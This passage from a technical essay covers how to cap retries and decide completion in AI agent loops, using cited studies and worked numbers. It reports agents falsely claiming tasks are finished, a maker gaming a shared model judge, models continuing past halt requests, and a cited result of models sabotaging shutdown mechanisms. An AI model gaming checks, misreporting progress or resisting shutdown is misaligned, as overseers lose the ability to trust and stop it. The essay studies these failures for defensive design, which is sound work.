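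| Attempt | Chance that a bug still open is repairable (per cent) | Average gain from this attempt | Correct patches accepted so far | Wrong patches accepted so far | Share of accepted patches that are correct (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | +0.150 | 225 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 36 | +0.079 | 338 | 133 | 72 |
| 3 | 24 | +0.018 | 394 | 179 | 69 |
| 4 | 15 | −0.027 | 422 | 219 | 66 |
| 5 | 9 | −0.057 | 436 | 253 | 63 |
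| 10 | 0.5 | −0.097 | 450 | 376 | 54 |

The second column does most of the work. The checker rejects half of all patches for repairable bugs but 90 per cent of patches for the others, so repairable bugs leave the pile faster. After k rejections, the chance that a bug is repairable is

0.5^k / (0.5^k + 0.9^k)

An attempt gains 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 points on a repairable bug and loses 0.10 on an impossible one, so it is worth making only while the chance that the bug is repairable is above one in five. After three rejections, that chance has fallen to 15 per cent, so the fourth attempt loses points even though it costs nothing to run. Later attempts lose even more, so they cannot make up for the fourth.

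With these numbers, the best limit is three attempts, two fewer than the shop allows. This limit falls as the loss from a wrong patch grows relative to the gain from a correct one. It is four attempts if the loss is half the gain, and one if the loss is twice the gain. If the loss is more than three times the gain, the loop should not run.

Stroebl and colleagues use the same reasoning in an appendix, with figures from Llama 3.1 8B. They treat 58 per cent of tasks as easy, with an 87 per cent chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13 per cent chance. Their checker passes every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. From these figures, the best limit works out to three attempts if the penalty for a false acceptance is 0.7 points, two if it is one point, and one if it is two points.

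### What later measurements add

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a pattern similar to the example in which half the bugs are hopeless. It draws on a public collection of 10,000 attempts at each of 128 maths problems. Llama-3-8B solved a problem 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer on 96 per cent of them. The actual figure was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

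In the example, the share of accepted patches that are wrong also rises, from 25 per cent on the first attempt to 58 per cent on the fourth. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a similar rise. They grouped maths problems by how many attempts a model needed to pass an automatic checker, and human experts re-marked a sample of the solutions that passed. The experts judged 28 per cent wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35 per cent at three or four, and 49 per cent at five to eight.

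Two model judges flagged far fewer wrong solutions. For problems that took five to eight attempts, one marked 24 per cent of solutions wrong and the other 13 per cent. A designer who uses a model to audit a loop could therefore allow too many attempts. Rao and colleagues were collecting training data for small models and worry particularly about right answers reached by broken reasoning, so their percentages may not apply to code.

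Iyengar's most useful result for a designer is that f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, depends on the maker as well as the checker. On the same HumanEval tests, f was 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 per cent for GPT-4o. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are subtle enough to get past the tests. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that a larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong, because that is a share of passing programs, not of wrong ones. The ceiling depends on the share Stroebl and colleagues measured.

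Both can hold. For example, if the strong model writes a correct program 90 per cent of the time and the weak one 10 per cent, and all correct programs pass, then with Iyengar's values of f, about 97 per cent of the strong model's passing programs would be correct, compared with 88 per cent of the weak model's.

Iyengar re-analysed old HumanEval programs released by Stroebl and colleagues, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. Iyengar also found the same ordering among three models on a separate set of programming contests. It is probably safest to measure f again whenever the maker changes, since an upgrade that raises p can also make the checker less reliable.

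### When one attempt depends on the last

The formulas assume that attempts are independent, but real loops break this assumption in opposite directions. A maker may submit nearly the same wrong patch each time. A deterministic test suite would then keep returning the same verdict, and the chance of a false acceptance would stay near 10 per cent instead of rising to 65. Extra attempts would then waste money but do little other harm.

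Feedback has less predictable effects. The list of failed tests can raise p by helping the maker repair genuine faults, but it can also raise f from one attempt to the next if the maker fixes only what the checker measures and leaves the rest of the program broken.

Statisticians know this problem from the holdout set, data that an analyst keeps back to test a model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and others, explains that a holdout gives a valid estimate because the model was built without it. Once the analyst uses the score to adjust the model and tests it on the same holdout, the model is no longer independent of that data. The paper's aim was a method for reusing a holdout safely.

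In a machine-learning competition, a contestant who knows nothing about the subject could submit random answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, then change one answer at a time and keep each change that raises the score. The score would be perfect within 101 submissions, but the contestant would still be guessing on new questions.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that resists overfitting through repeated submissions. It announces a new score only when a submission beats the same team's previous best by a clear margin, so contestants learn nothing from smaller changes. Before this paper, organisers had mostly relied on rounding scores and on limiting how often a team could resubmit, which is effectively a breaker. A follow-up, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), found that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number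 of accounts a contestant holds.

Running three agents against one hidden test suite, or restarting a session that has used up its attempts, is like opening multiple accounts, because each new session gets a fresh allowance while the suite keeps leaking information. The breaker should therefore count attempts per checker, across all sessions that use it. Returning only a verdict also slows the leak, and in Park and Choi's small experiment it hindered the maker only slightly.

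When the checker is a model, the maker can tailor its work to what that model scores highly. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay against a rubric and gave advice, the author rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Human annotators scored the essays with the same rubric, each seeing only one version of any essay.

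When GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell by the last version. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the loop, not simply from using a model as the judge. Sharing the conversation seemed to matter most. When author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant.

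GPT-4 showed a smaller effect, and its human scores were rising again by the end. The experiment covered only 23 original essays and two models that are now old, so its results don't establish how many rounds are safe today. They are still a reason to have a fresh judge score the final version before the loop accepts it.

### A stopping rule that allows for adaptation

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, offer a stopping rule that stays valid however the maker responds to feedback. The rule requires a log of past runs in which someone has established which candidates were correct.

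At each attempt, the rule compares the checker's latest scores with those that wrong candidates received at the same point in the logged runs. The resulting number averages at most 1 when the candidate is wrong, so a large value is evidence that the candidate is right. The designer chooses a tolerable rate of false acceptance and divides it among the attempts. With a rate of 10 per cent spread evenly over 50 attempts, the first accepted candidate would need a value of 500. Because this threshold is often stricter than necessary, Hegazy and colleagues use a second batch of labelled runs to lower it as far as the guarantee allows.

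In a simulation where the checker's scores gradually shifted to favour wrong candidates, 8.2 per cent of runs using the rule ended in a false acceptance, with the target set at 10 per cent. The rule was also applied to protein design, where a program that needs little compute scored each structure and AlphaFold 3, which needs more, decided whether it was right.

The 10 per cent is a share of all runs, including those that accept nothing, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If only a fifth of runs accepted anything, half of the accepted work could be wrong and the rule would still meet its target. The rule also needs a lot of labelled data, 600 runs in the simulation and 299 for each protein generator. It assumes that future runs resemble the logged ones, so a new maker would need a new log. A small company is unlikely to have such a log, but a company that runs the same kind of loop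 thousands of times a day might.

### A checker that is almost never wrong

The fault lies in the checker, and a good enough checker justifies many attempts. The example below repeats the shop's case with the same maker and the same mix of bugs, but with better checkers.

| Wrong patches that the checker passes (per cent) | Best limit | Correct patches accepted, of 1,000 bugs | Wrong patches accepted |
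|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 394 | 179 |
| 1 | 7 | 487 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 499 | 6 |

The limits stay fairly low because the maker repairs most of the repairable bugs within a few tries. The checker's error rate matters far more on harder work. Suppose the maker can solve half the tasks, but each attempt at those succeeds only 5 per cent of the time. If the checker passes 10 per cent of wrong work, even the first attempt loses value, but if it passes only 0.1 per cent, the loop should allow up to 83 attempts.

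Stroebl and colleagues name proof checkers as the clearest case. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof, so it won't accept an invalid proof even if the maker submits thousands of them. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. False rejections matter less here because the maker can try again, unless the checker rejects every correct solution, as the shop's test without a network connection did.

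If a designer has money for either more attempts or a better checker, the better checker is often the better choice. Emadi uses invented numbers to compare two ways to spend 12 units when each candidate has a 20 per cent chance of being right. A cheap selector, which picks a right answer 65 per cent of the time when there is one, leaves enough money for ten candidates, and the final answer is right 58 per cent of the time. A more expensive selector, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time, leaves enough for only six candidates, but the final answer is right 70 per cent of the time. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of automated discovery, similarly concludes that checking deserves more effort when wrong candidates are plentiful and new correct ones are rare. Both conditions develop in the pool that remains after several rejections.

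Calling a mediocre checker repeatedly improves results less reliably. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen model judge with the majority verdict of nine calls. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine calls raised the share of correct final answers by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64. On a set of maths problems, they made almost no difference because a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges.

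A stricter checker can also be the wrong choice when few attempts are allowed. Iyengar found that filtering a single patch through a model judge reduced the share of real software bugs fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because the judge rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. Strict judging helped only with four or more attempts. This comparison does not penalize submitting a wrong patch, so a team that publishes patches automatically might still prefer the filter.

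### What the breaker has to know

Calculating a limit on attempts requires five quantities: how many tasks are beyond the maker, how often it succeeds on the others, how often the checker passes correct work, how often it passes wrong work, and how much harm a false acceptance does compared with the benefit of a correct one. Few programmers know all five, but they can use a log of past runs as a shortcut.

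An attempt is worth making if a correct acceptance is likely enough to outweigh the risk of a false one. To estimate this, the programmer can group past accepted patches by attempt number and have a person, or a much larger test suite, check which were right. If accepting a wrong patch does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the limit should be the last attempt at which more than half of the accepted patches were right. If the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. By the human marks in Rao and colleagues' study, the first threshold would just about allow eight attempts, and the second would allow fewer than two. Some runs have to go past the usual limit so that the log includes later attempts.

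Jobs with several steps need higher limits. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses runs that end after a fixed number of rejections in a row. If the checker rejects half of all attempts, a limit of three lets 87.5 per cent of single steps succeed, but only 26 per cent of ten-step jobs. A limit of five lets 73 per cent of those jobs succeed, but it also gives each step more chances to end in a false acceptance.

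The maker is badly placed to set the limit, because whenever it can suggest another change, it has a reason to continue. It has the current bug and its latest proposed fix to go on, but no record of how similar bugs turned out. Its confidence is a poor substitute for that record, since Park and Choi's maker made the same claim for every edit, good or bad.

The checker's last verdict is also not enough to decide whether to allow another attempt, because "fail" looks the same after the first attempt and the ninth. In the shop's example, the chance that the bug is repairable is 36 per cent after one rejection and 0.5 per cent after nine. Each rejection is evidence for giving up, but a loop that starts again on every "fail" uses it only to trigger another attempt.

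A more detailed verdict can justify some flexibility in the number of attempts. If the number of failed tests drops from twelve to two, the bug is probably repairable, and a fixed rule could grant an extra attempt. But the maker can learn to reduce that number without fixing the bug, so even the extra attempts need a maximum set before the loop starts.

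## Who may declare the work finished

A limit on attempts stops a loop that keeps failing, but it doesn't prevent a component from ending the loop too soon by wrongly declaring the work finished.

Agents that operate a computer's desktop usually fail by claiming success before the task is done. In *CURA* (2026), 64 of 71 failed runs ended this way, and only six ran out of steps. By contrast, 147 runs by a weaker agent in the same study reached the 100-step limit. A step budget therefore limits the weaker agent's failures, but it does not prevent the stronger agent from stopping early and wrongly claiming success.

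An agent can also stop early without claiming success. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max was given a whole research project but had only a hypothesis and no experiments after four turns and about 65 seconds. It then announced that it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction, but an unattended loop has nobody to give that instruction.

### Which component decides in practice

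Programmers usually build agent loops with a framework, a library that supplies the loop and its stopping rule. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines where 17 frameworks get the signal to continue or stop. In 13 the signal comes from the model, and in three it comes from the framework's own code. The documentation for the remaining framework, CrewAI, did not make the source clear.

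The model can signal that it is finished in several ways. CAMEL looks for a fixed phrase in the model's text, and smolagents waits for the model to call a tool named `final_answer`. The agent toolkits of OpenAI and Anthropic stop when the model replies without calling a tool, which is also when the evaluator behind Claude Code's goal command runs. Under this no-tool-call rule, an agent that pauses halfway to comment on its progress ends the loop. OpenHands, a coding agent, records such a reply as "finished", although it has a separate status for being stuck.

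Some developers openly acknowledge that the worker declares its own work finished. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) quotes the documentation of an agent harness that DeepSeek released in August 2026, which describes completion as "worker self-declaration". The harness checks that whoever makes the declaration is entitled to make it, but not that the work is done.

Wang and colleagues chose well-known frameworks to cover a range of designs rather than sampling at random, so the count of 13 out of 17 doesn't show how most deployed agents stop. Several of the 13 also have a hard cap as a backstop, such as the default 20-step limit in Vercel's toolkit.

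### Whether models know how far they have got

In one of Wang and colleagues' test runs, a GPT model had to fix a customer's slow mobile connection. The task required at least 200 megabits per second. The last measurement was 27.5, but the model called the tool that signals completion, and the loop stopped.

Wang and colleagues measured how often models misjudge their progress by modifying τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. They required the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag indicating whether it was gathering information, ready to act, partway through or finished. A program replayed the conversation and determined the right tag from the state of the simulated phone and accounts. The program could not distinguish gathering information from being ready to act, so it accepted either tag before the agent had acted.

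Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks mostly left the tag out. The table gives results for five of the others.

| Model | Correct before acting (per cent) | Correct partway through (per cent) | Correct after completion (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 6 | 89 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 12 | 87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 42 | 68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99 | 74 | 64 |

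The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra depend on lenient scoring. Both models put tags inside a data format that the original scoring program rejected, and under strict scoring Astra gets zero throughout.

The older models usually erred by naming a stage they had already left. Among the five models that did worst partway through a task, only 10 to 18 per cent of the wrong tags claimed completion too early. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a wrong tag after completion, the tag always named an earlier stage, so a loop that relied on their reports would keep working on a finished task. Wording may explain part of this, because some tasks correctly end with transferring the customer to a person, and models may not count an unsolved problem as "completed".

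A second test, StageIF, used 12 scripted scenarios so the researchers could decide exactly when a report was due. Six of the seven models in the main comparison reported correctly 29 to 89 percentage points less often during the task than at the end. Here the models mostly failed by omitting the report or calling the next tool instead. Telling them the true stage did not generally help, so not knowing the stage can't be the main cause of these failures.

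When Wang and colleagues took away the tool for the remaining step and noted that another system would handle it, false reports of completion rose from 6 to 64 per cent, though the step was still undone. The models may have reasonably taken "completed" to mean that nothing remained for them to do. The result matters particularly for loops that divide work among several agents, because a breaker that acted on such a report would end the task with a step missing.

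Asking the model again is a poor safeguard against false claims of completion, because models repeated such claims in all 820 follow-ups. A direct question did help when models had left out the tag at the information-gathering stage, producing the right stage 98 per cent of the time.

The stopping rule also affected how many tasks got done. In a further trial with eight models, loops that stopped on a "completed" tag or a missing tag finished 41 per cent of tasks. Missing tags ended 23 per cent of those runs, and premature claims of completion ended under 2 per cent. Loops that stopped when the model called no tool finished 54 per cent of tasks. A version in which the program itself read the task's state finished 81 per cent, but only when its prompts told the model to fill in missing details with defaults, as the simulated user did in the other versions. Without that instruction, it finished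 41 per cent. The versions also differed in other ways, so the stopping rule alone does not account for the 81 per cent.

Wang and colleagues describe StageIF as a stress test of whether a model's report is fit to control a loop. They do not claim that deployed systems commonly use their four tags, and they do not rank the models, because each result applies to a model with particular settings. They conclude that a program should check a progress report against the state of the task wherever it can read that state.

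### Evidence that must accompany the claim

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tests evidence-carrying termination, a design in which the model's claim to be finished does not count on its own. The design suits tasks whose answer comes from looking things up and calculating. Suppose the shop asks an agent which discount code cost it the most in August.

1. Before the run, somebody other than the agent writes a contract. It lists the answers required, the products and dates they must cover, the calculations allowed, how much evidence each answer needs and how much rounding is acceptable.
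2. During the run, a trusted program called the adapter records every tool call in a ledger. Each entry, or receipt, holds a digital fingerprint of what the agent asked and what came back, and notes whether the call succeeded and what it covered.
3. To finish, the agent submits a certificate. For each required answer it gives the value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that leads from them to the value. The certificate also carries fingerprints of the task and the ledger, which tie it to this run.
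4. A verifier, which is an ordinary program, checks that the fingerprints match and that every required answer is there. It confirms that each receipt exists, records a successful call and covers the right products and dates. It then repeats the calculation and compares the result with the claimed value.

If every check passes, the verifier returns "complete". If any check fails, it returns "continue" with a reason code. For example, if an agent cited July's orders, the code would show that its evidence covers the wrong dates. The controller (the program that runs the loop), rather than the verifier, decides whether the run is stuck, using a separate rule about whether anything is left to try.

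Liu first tested the verifier on frozen records of 36 tasks and on eight damaged versions of each, with faults such as a missing answer, a changed value or a receipt that did not exist. The verifier accepted all 36 sound records and none of the 288 damaged ones. A stopping rule copied from existing agent code accepted 252 of the damaged records. A model that read the whole record accepted only 56 of them, but it also rejected half of the sound ones.

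Liu designed the damage to match the verifier's checks, so a perfect score was almost certain. The more informative result is that a reference rule given the right answers still accepted 144 of the damaged records. Presumably half of the kinds of damage spoil the evidence but leave the answer right, so an answer can be correct without being supported.

### What the rule changed in live runs

The main experiment let agents carry on working. It used 24 new tasks, each with two starting points. In one, the agent had all the evidence it needed, and in the other, some was missing but obtainable. Each starting point was run three times under each of four stopping policies, for a total of 576 runs. Each run allowed four decisions and three further tool calls. Liu set aside two tasks that tested trust in the ledger itself, which left 66 runs per policy from each starting point.

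| Stopping policy | Unsupported early endings, of 66 incomplete starts | Refusals to finish, of 66 complete starts | Supported completions, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied stopping rule | 47 | 0 | 84 |
| Controller: the same rule plus one recovery attempt | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Model that reads the whole record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The zero in the first column is by design, because the verifier cannot accept an answer without support. Liu had to find out whether the rule would also block good work, and on these tasks it did not. Supported completions were slightly more common than under the controller, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

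The totals also suggest that evidence-carrying termination mostly turned unsupported endings into unfinished runs. If all 66 runs with complete evidence finished properly, the controller brought 26 of the runs with incomplete evidence to a supported answer and ended the other 40 without one. Evidence-carrying termination brought 31 to a supported answer and left 35 unfinished. This is an improvement because a person can see that an unfinished run needs attention, but something still has to end those 35 runs, and here it was the fixed budget.

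Compared with the controller, the rule added an average of 0.9 decisions, 4,653 tokens, 2.3 seconds and a quarter of a US cent per run. These figures exclude the work of writing a contract for each kind of task, which is probably the larger burden.

On three kinds of fault absent from the first study, evidence-carrying termination had no unsupported early endings in 18 runs, compared with six for the controller. It reached a supported answer in 31 of 36 runs, compared with 30 for the controller. The new faults were still contract breaches, which the verifier is designed to catch. All the data were synthetic and one set of models did all the planning, so Liu makes no claim about ordinary use.

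A gate with no evidence of its own rejects far fewer false claims of completion. *CANDID* (2026) tested two such gates for desktop agents. Both gates relied on the model's own observations and predictions. One accepted a claim only if repeated samples from the model were unanimous, and it rejected 26 per cent of the false claims. The other used a written verification by the model and rejected 15 per cent.

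A program can control when work counts as finished without requiring a full certificate. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes formal mathematics. After any edit, the system discards the last successful compilation result, so an outdated result cannot end the run. If the model replies three times in a row without calling a tool and the work has not passed, the system ends the run and records it as failed, whereas OpenHands would record it as finished. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026), a design study without performance results, recommends giving the verifier read-only access. Read-only access prevents the verifier from repairing the work and then approving its own repair.

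### A monitor that can reopen a finished run

In the designs so far, a component outside the maker can reject the maker's claim that the work is finished when the maker submits it. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes a monitor that can act even after the agent has stopped.

Their agent had to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn, so the obvious fix was to lower its predictions. That raises the average score but can ruin the predictions for boreal forest, which does burn. In one run the agent produced an aggressive and a gentle version of this fix. The aggressive version had the higher overall score, 0.6774 against 0.6767, but the difference was within the noise. It cut the accuracy score for boreal forest by 0.086, while the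 gentle version cut it by 0.004.

The monitor is a separate process that starts the agent and watches it work. When the agent reaches a decision and its result files have stopped changing, the monitor sends a summary to a judge, which is a language model. The judge reports whether the work meets the terms of the task, how it would classify the candidate and whether to intervene. The monitor then sends nothing, sends a correction or reopens the run. Only the monitor can record a run as finished, so the agent's final report does not end the run.

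Srinivasan and Paragiri made the judge advisory because it can be wrong and they did not want its mistakes to reach the agent unfiltered. They do not explain how the monitor would recognise a mistaken verdict, so it is hard to say how much the filter protects the agent. The judge used the same model as the agent, GPT-5.5. Its advantage was that it judged the regional results instead of simply following the average.

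In the fire run, the judge rejected the aggressive version and the gentle one was accepted. In another run, the monitor didn't let the agent stop until it had tried combinations it had skipped. The monitor then certified the original model as the best available, so the extra work didn't change the answer. In a third run, the monitor kept the agent from stopping at a candidate whose improvement was within the noise. An extra paragraph in the prompt, asking the agent to borrow ideas from other fields, had not prevented such early stops.

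The clearest evidence is a single certified run, and Srinivasan and Paragiri leave open how often the monitor would change a result. One of their strongest candidates came from a run without the monitor. The experiment shows that an outside monitor can overrule an agent's choice, but not that having one usually improves the outcome.

### Permission to finish and permission to continue

When Liu's verifier returns "continue", it means only that the evidence is insufficient to let the loop finish. It doesn't mean that another attempt would supply the missing evidence, or that the loop has permission to make one.

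The two permissions also need opposite defaults. If Liu's verifier crashes, it returns "continue". This is safe for accepting work, because a broken verifier then approves nothing, but unsafe for spending, because the agent keeps working even though the verifier cannot approve the result.

Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by giving the checker a third verdict for cases it cannot judge. The designer declares who owns each file before the run, and the verdict depends on who owns the faulty one. If the shop's patch is unreadable, the maker is at fault, so the checker rejects the patch and the maker may try again. If the file of correct totals is unreadable, the maker is not allowed to do anything that would help, so the loop stops with an error.

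| Situation | May the loop finish as done? | May it try again? |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is complete | Yes | No need |
| The evidence is missing and attempts remain | No | Yes |
| The evidence is missing and the budget is spent | No | No |
| The checker itself is broken | No | No |

A component that can reopen finished work can prolong the run, so it needs a limit too. Srinivasan and Paragiri describe no cap on how often their monitor may reopen a run. A monitor that always found more to explore could keep the agent working indefinitely, even if each pass were bounded.

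Bhardwaj and colleagues work out what such a cap has to look like for a job of several steps, where a failure late in the job can send an earlier step back for repair. Reopening a step restores its allowance of attempts, since otherwise it could do nothing. If each step also had its own allowance of reopenings, and reopening restored that as well, two steps could send each other back forever with credit always showing on both counters. The limit on reopenings must therefore be a single number for the whole job that nothing resets. If R is that number,

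total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × the sum of the steps' attempt limits

A job with three steps of five attempts each can use at most 15 attempts. Allowing two reopenings raises the maximum to 45, which the owner can calculate before the run starts. The count must survive a restart. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep it in the job's permanent log, and when they removed that safeguard as a test, the run never ended. By the same reasoning, the component that decides to reopen a job should not also set R, the number of reopenings allowed.

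### Evidence that is correct only in form

Evidence can satisfy every rule even when the result is wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues found this problem in their own catalogue of loops. In one loop, the agent had to repair a set of accounts, and the checker required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An agent that deleted all the transactions would have passed, because debits and credits would both be zero and no transaction would lack a category. The prompt forbade deleting rows, but the checker did not test for deletions.

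Another checker, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched documents for citations to the law report series on its reference list and checked each one it found. It never checked invented citations to unlisted series, so documents containing them could pass. In total, Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks that passed because the thing to be checked was absent, all in reviewed code.

Evidence-carrying termination blocks the simplest version of this because the contract lists the answers that must be present, but it cannot make up for a bad contract. If the shop's contract requires the total of all August discounts but doesn't account for refunded orders, the agent can submit a flawless certificate for the wrong figure. Liu says that a certificate shows that the recorded run supports an answer, not that the answer is true.

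The objection is sound, but it isn't a reason to go back to trusting the model's word. An evidence rule confines the remaining errors to the contract, the adapter and the list of permitted calculations, which a person can inspect once and use for many runs. However, a gap in the contract lets the same error through every time, and people are probably less likely to look for it when they see a tidy certificate.

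Designers should therefore test a checker on work they know is wrong before they rely on it. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checkers until they accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged results. When they then damaged the work in new ways, the same checkers accepted 23 per cent of it. The earlier perfect score had shown only that the first set of tests could find no more faults in the checkers.

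As with the signup page, a model judge can catch some of what a fixed rule misses if the work must pass both. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that adding even a poor judge in this way can increase false rejections but never false acceptances, because the work must still satisfy the fixed rule. In the fire model, the aggressive version's higher score was genuine, but a judge that considered the regions could still reject it.

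## Stopping a loop that will not stop itself

In Liu's trial, a fixed budget ended the runs that never gathered enough evidence to finish. Some agent programs have no such budget. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for what they call infinite agentic loops, in which a program keeps calling a model, a tool or another agent with no effective limit on the repetition.

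They examined 6,549 agent projects written in Python and published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Their tool, IAL-Scan, analyses the code without running it:

1. It records the loops, model calls, tool calls, growing message lists and limits in a common format that covers eight agent frameworks.
2. It links these into a graph, including connections that a framework makes at run time, such as passing a tool's result back to the model. These often don't look like loops in the source code.
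3. It finds the cycles in the graph and keeps those that an agent can reach and that cost money or enlarge the conversation.
4. For each cycle, it works out what controls the repetition and whether any limit applies to it.

This produced 340 suspected cases in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 discarded the ones that looked harmless, which left 74. The researchers then read the code and confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects.

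| What repeats | Cases, of 68 |
|---|---|
| A retry after an error or a rejected output | 17 |
| Tool calls, for as long as the model requests them | 16 |
| Turns in a conversation between agents | 14 |
| A workflow that leads back to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 |
| Delegation to another agent, or feedback from an evaluator | 5 |

Fewer than one project in a hundred had a confirmed case, but the true number is higher. Hou and colleagues found seven more cases when they checked the alerts from two simpler methods, and their tool doesn't look for agents that merely fail to make progress. However, reading the code shows only that a loop could run forever, not that it has.

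Hou and colleagues don't count an exit as a limit if it depends on a model's output. By that standard, the ordinary cycle of Claude Code's goal command has no effective limit.

### Limits that miss the loop

In the bisheng project, a function keeps calling a model as long as its replies contain tool requests. Each web search adds two messages to the conversation, so the calls become more expensive. The code contains a `break`, but it exits only the inner loop that handles the tool requests from a single reply, and the outer loop then calls the model again.

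Two other projects retry without a limit when the model's output is unusable. LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and asks again whenever the program cannot read the plan or rejects it. An NVIDIA virtual assistant responds to an empty reply by adding the message "Respond with a real output" and calling the model again. Both checks are right to reject the output, but no other part of either program decides whether to allow another call.

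A turn limit can also apply to the wrong loop. Suppose the shop's model may take up to 20 turns to write each patch, and a judge sends rejected patches back. Each patch stays within the limit, but nothing limits the number of patches. Hou and colleagues therefore require a limit to constrain the path that repeats, not just appear near it.

IAL-Scan's six false alarms came from the opposite mistake. The loops it flagged did have limits, such as a framework's default of three iterations, but these were set in places the tool couldn't connect to the repetition. A programmer could easily misread the code in the same way. Asking a coding agent to look for unbounded loops helps only partly. Codex found 50 of the 68 cases, but it raised 140 alerts and hit a time or error limit on 75 of the 264 projects.

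### Asking an agent to stop

If a loop has no limit, an operator might tell the agent to stop. Munirathinam (2026) tested this in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* with a standard line of text that a server can add to its output to ask an AI agent to halt.

Six models each did a mock task 20 times, and a request to stop appeared partway through each run. The models stopped in 28 of the 120 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, and the other five models stopped in eight of their 100. In total, the models took 195 further actions after the request.

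The models' failure to notice the request explains only part of this. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were checking the health of a server and never mentioned a halt request at the end of a command's output. When the same text arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but still finished the task first. Only a few harmless commands remained, so the models may have been wrapping up rather than disregarding the request, and a longer task might give a different result. Most of the models in both experiments are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

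In another 120 runs of the mock task, the surrounding program searched every tool result for the halt line and, when it found the line, ended the loop without calling the model again. The model had no chance to continue, so all 120 runs stopped. This result shows that the code worked with six models' ways of calling tools, but it does not measure how willing the models were to stop. In 60 control runs, the program never ended the loop by mistake.

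Munirathinam doesn't claim that this protects against an adversarial agent. It has no effect on an agent that can act outside the loop or keep its tool results away from the program. Munirathinam cites a 2025 study by Schlatter and others in which several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to complete their task. The search for a halt line also has a smaller weakness, because anyone who can plant the line in a web page that the agent reads can end the run.

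### Why a counter and a clock are enough

A program can guarantee that a loop ends without understanding the task. Suppose the breaker has a counter that starts at N and that the maker cannot change. Before each attempt, the breaker follows three steps:

1. If the counter is zero, end the loop.
2. Subtract one from the counter and save the result.
3. Start the attempt, and kill it if it is still running after time T.

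The counter is a whole number that only goes down, so at most N attempts can start. Each lasts at most T, so apart from the moments the breaker itself needs,

total time ≤ N × T

With five attempts of ten minutes each, the shop's loop ends within 50 minutes, even if the model gives false reports of its progress and the checker gets every verdict wrong.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) proves the first half of this for a loop with four stopping rules. The proof works because no setting can switch off the fourth rule, a maximum number of rounds. That rule doesn't limit how long a round lasts.

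The breaker has to reduce the count of remaining attempts before each attempt starts. Otherwise, an attempt that crashed the harness would never be counted, and a service that automatically restarts crashed programs could repeat it forever. The time limit has to cover the checker's work as well as the maker's. Killing an attempt has to kill everything the attempt started. Because killing an attempt may leave files half edited, the harness should then restore the last accepted version.

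### How retries, helpers and restarts defeat the counter

The guarantee fails if work can repeat without reducing the counter. Nested retries are probably the most common cause. Suppose the shop's harness allows five attempts, the agent framework runs each failed step up to five times, and the library that contacts the model sends each failed request up to five times. If the model service is down, one bug can cause 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 calls, although the harness records only five attempts.

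The effect on running time depends on what the time limit covers. A two-minute limit on each whole attempt still ends the loop within ten minutes. If the same limit applies only to each call, 125 calls can take more than four hours.

Counting retries instead of attempts understates the total number of calls. The tutorial site awesome-everything credits Google's handbook on reliable services with an example in which three layers of four attempts each produce 64 calls. In the site's own example, four layers each "retry 3 times" and produce 81 calls. But three retries after a first try make four attempts, so the total would be 256.

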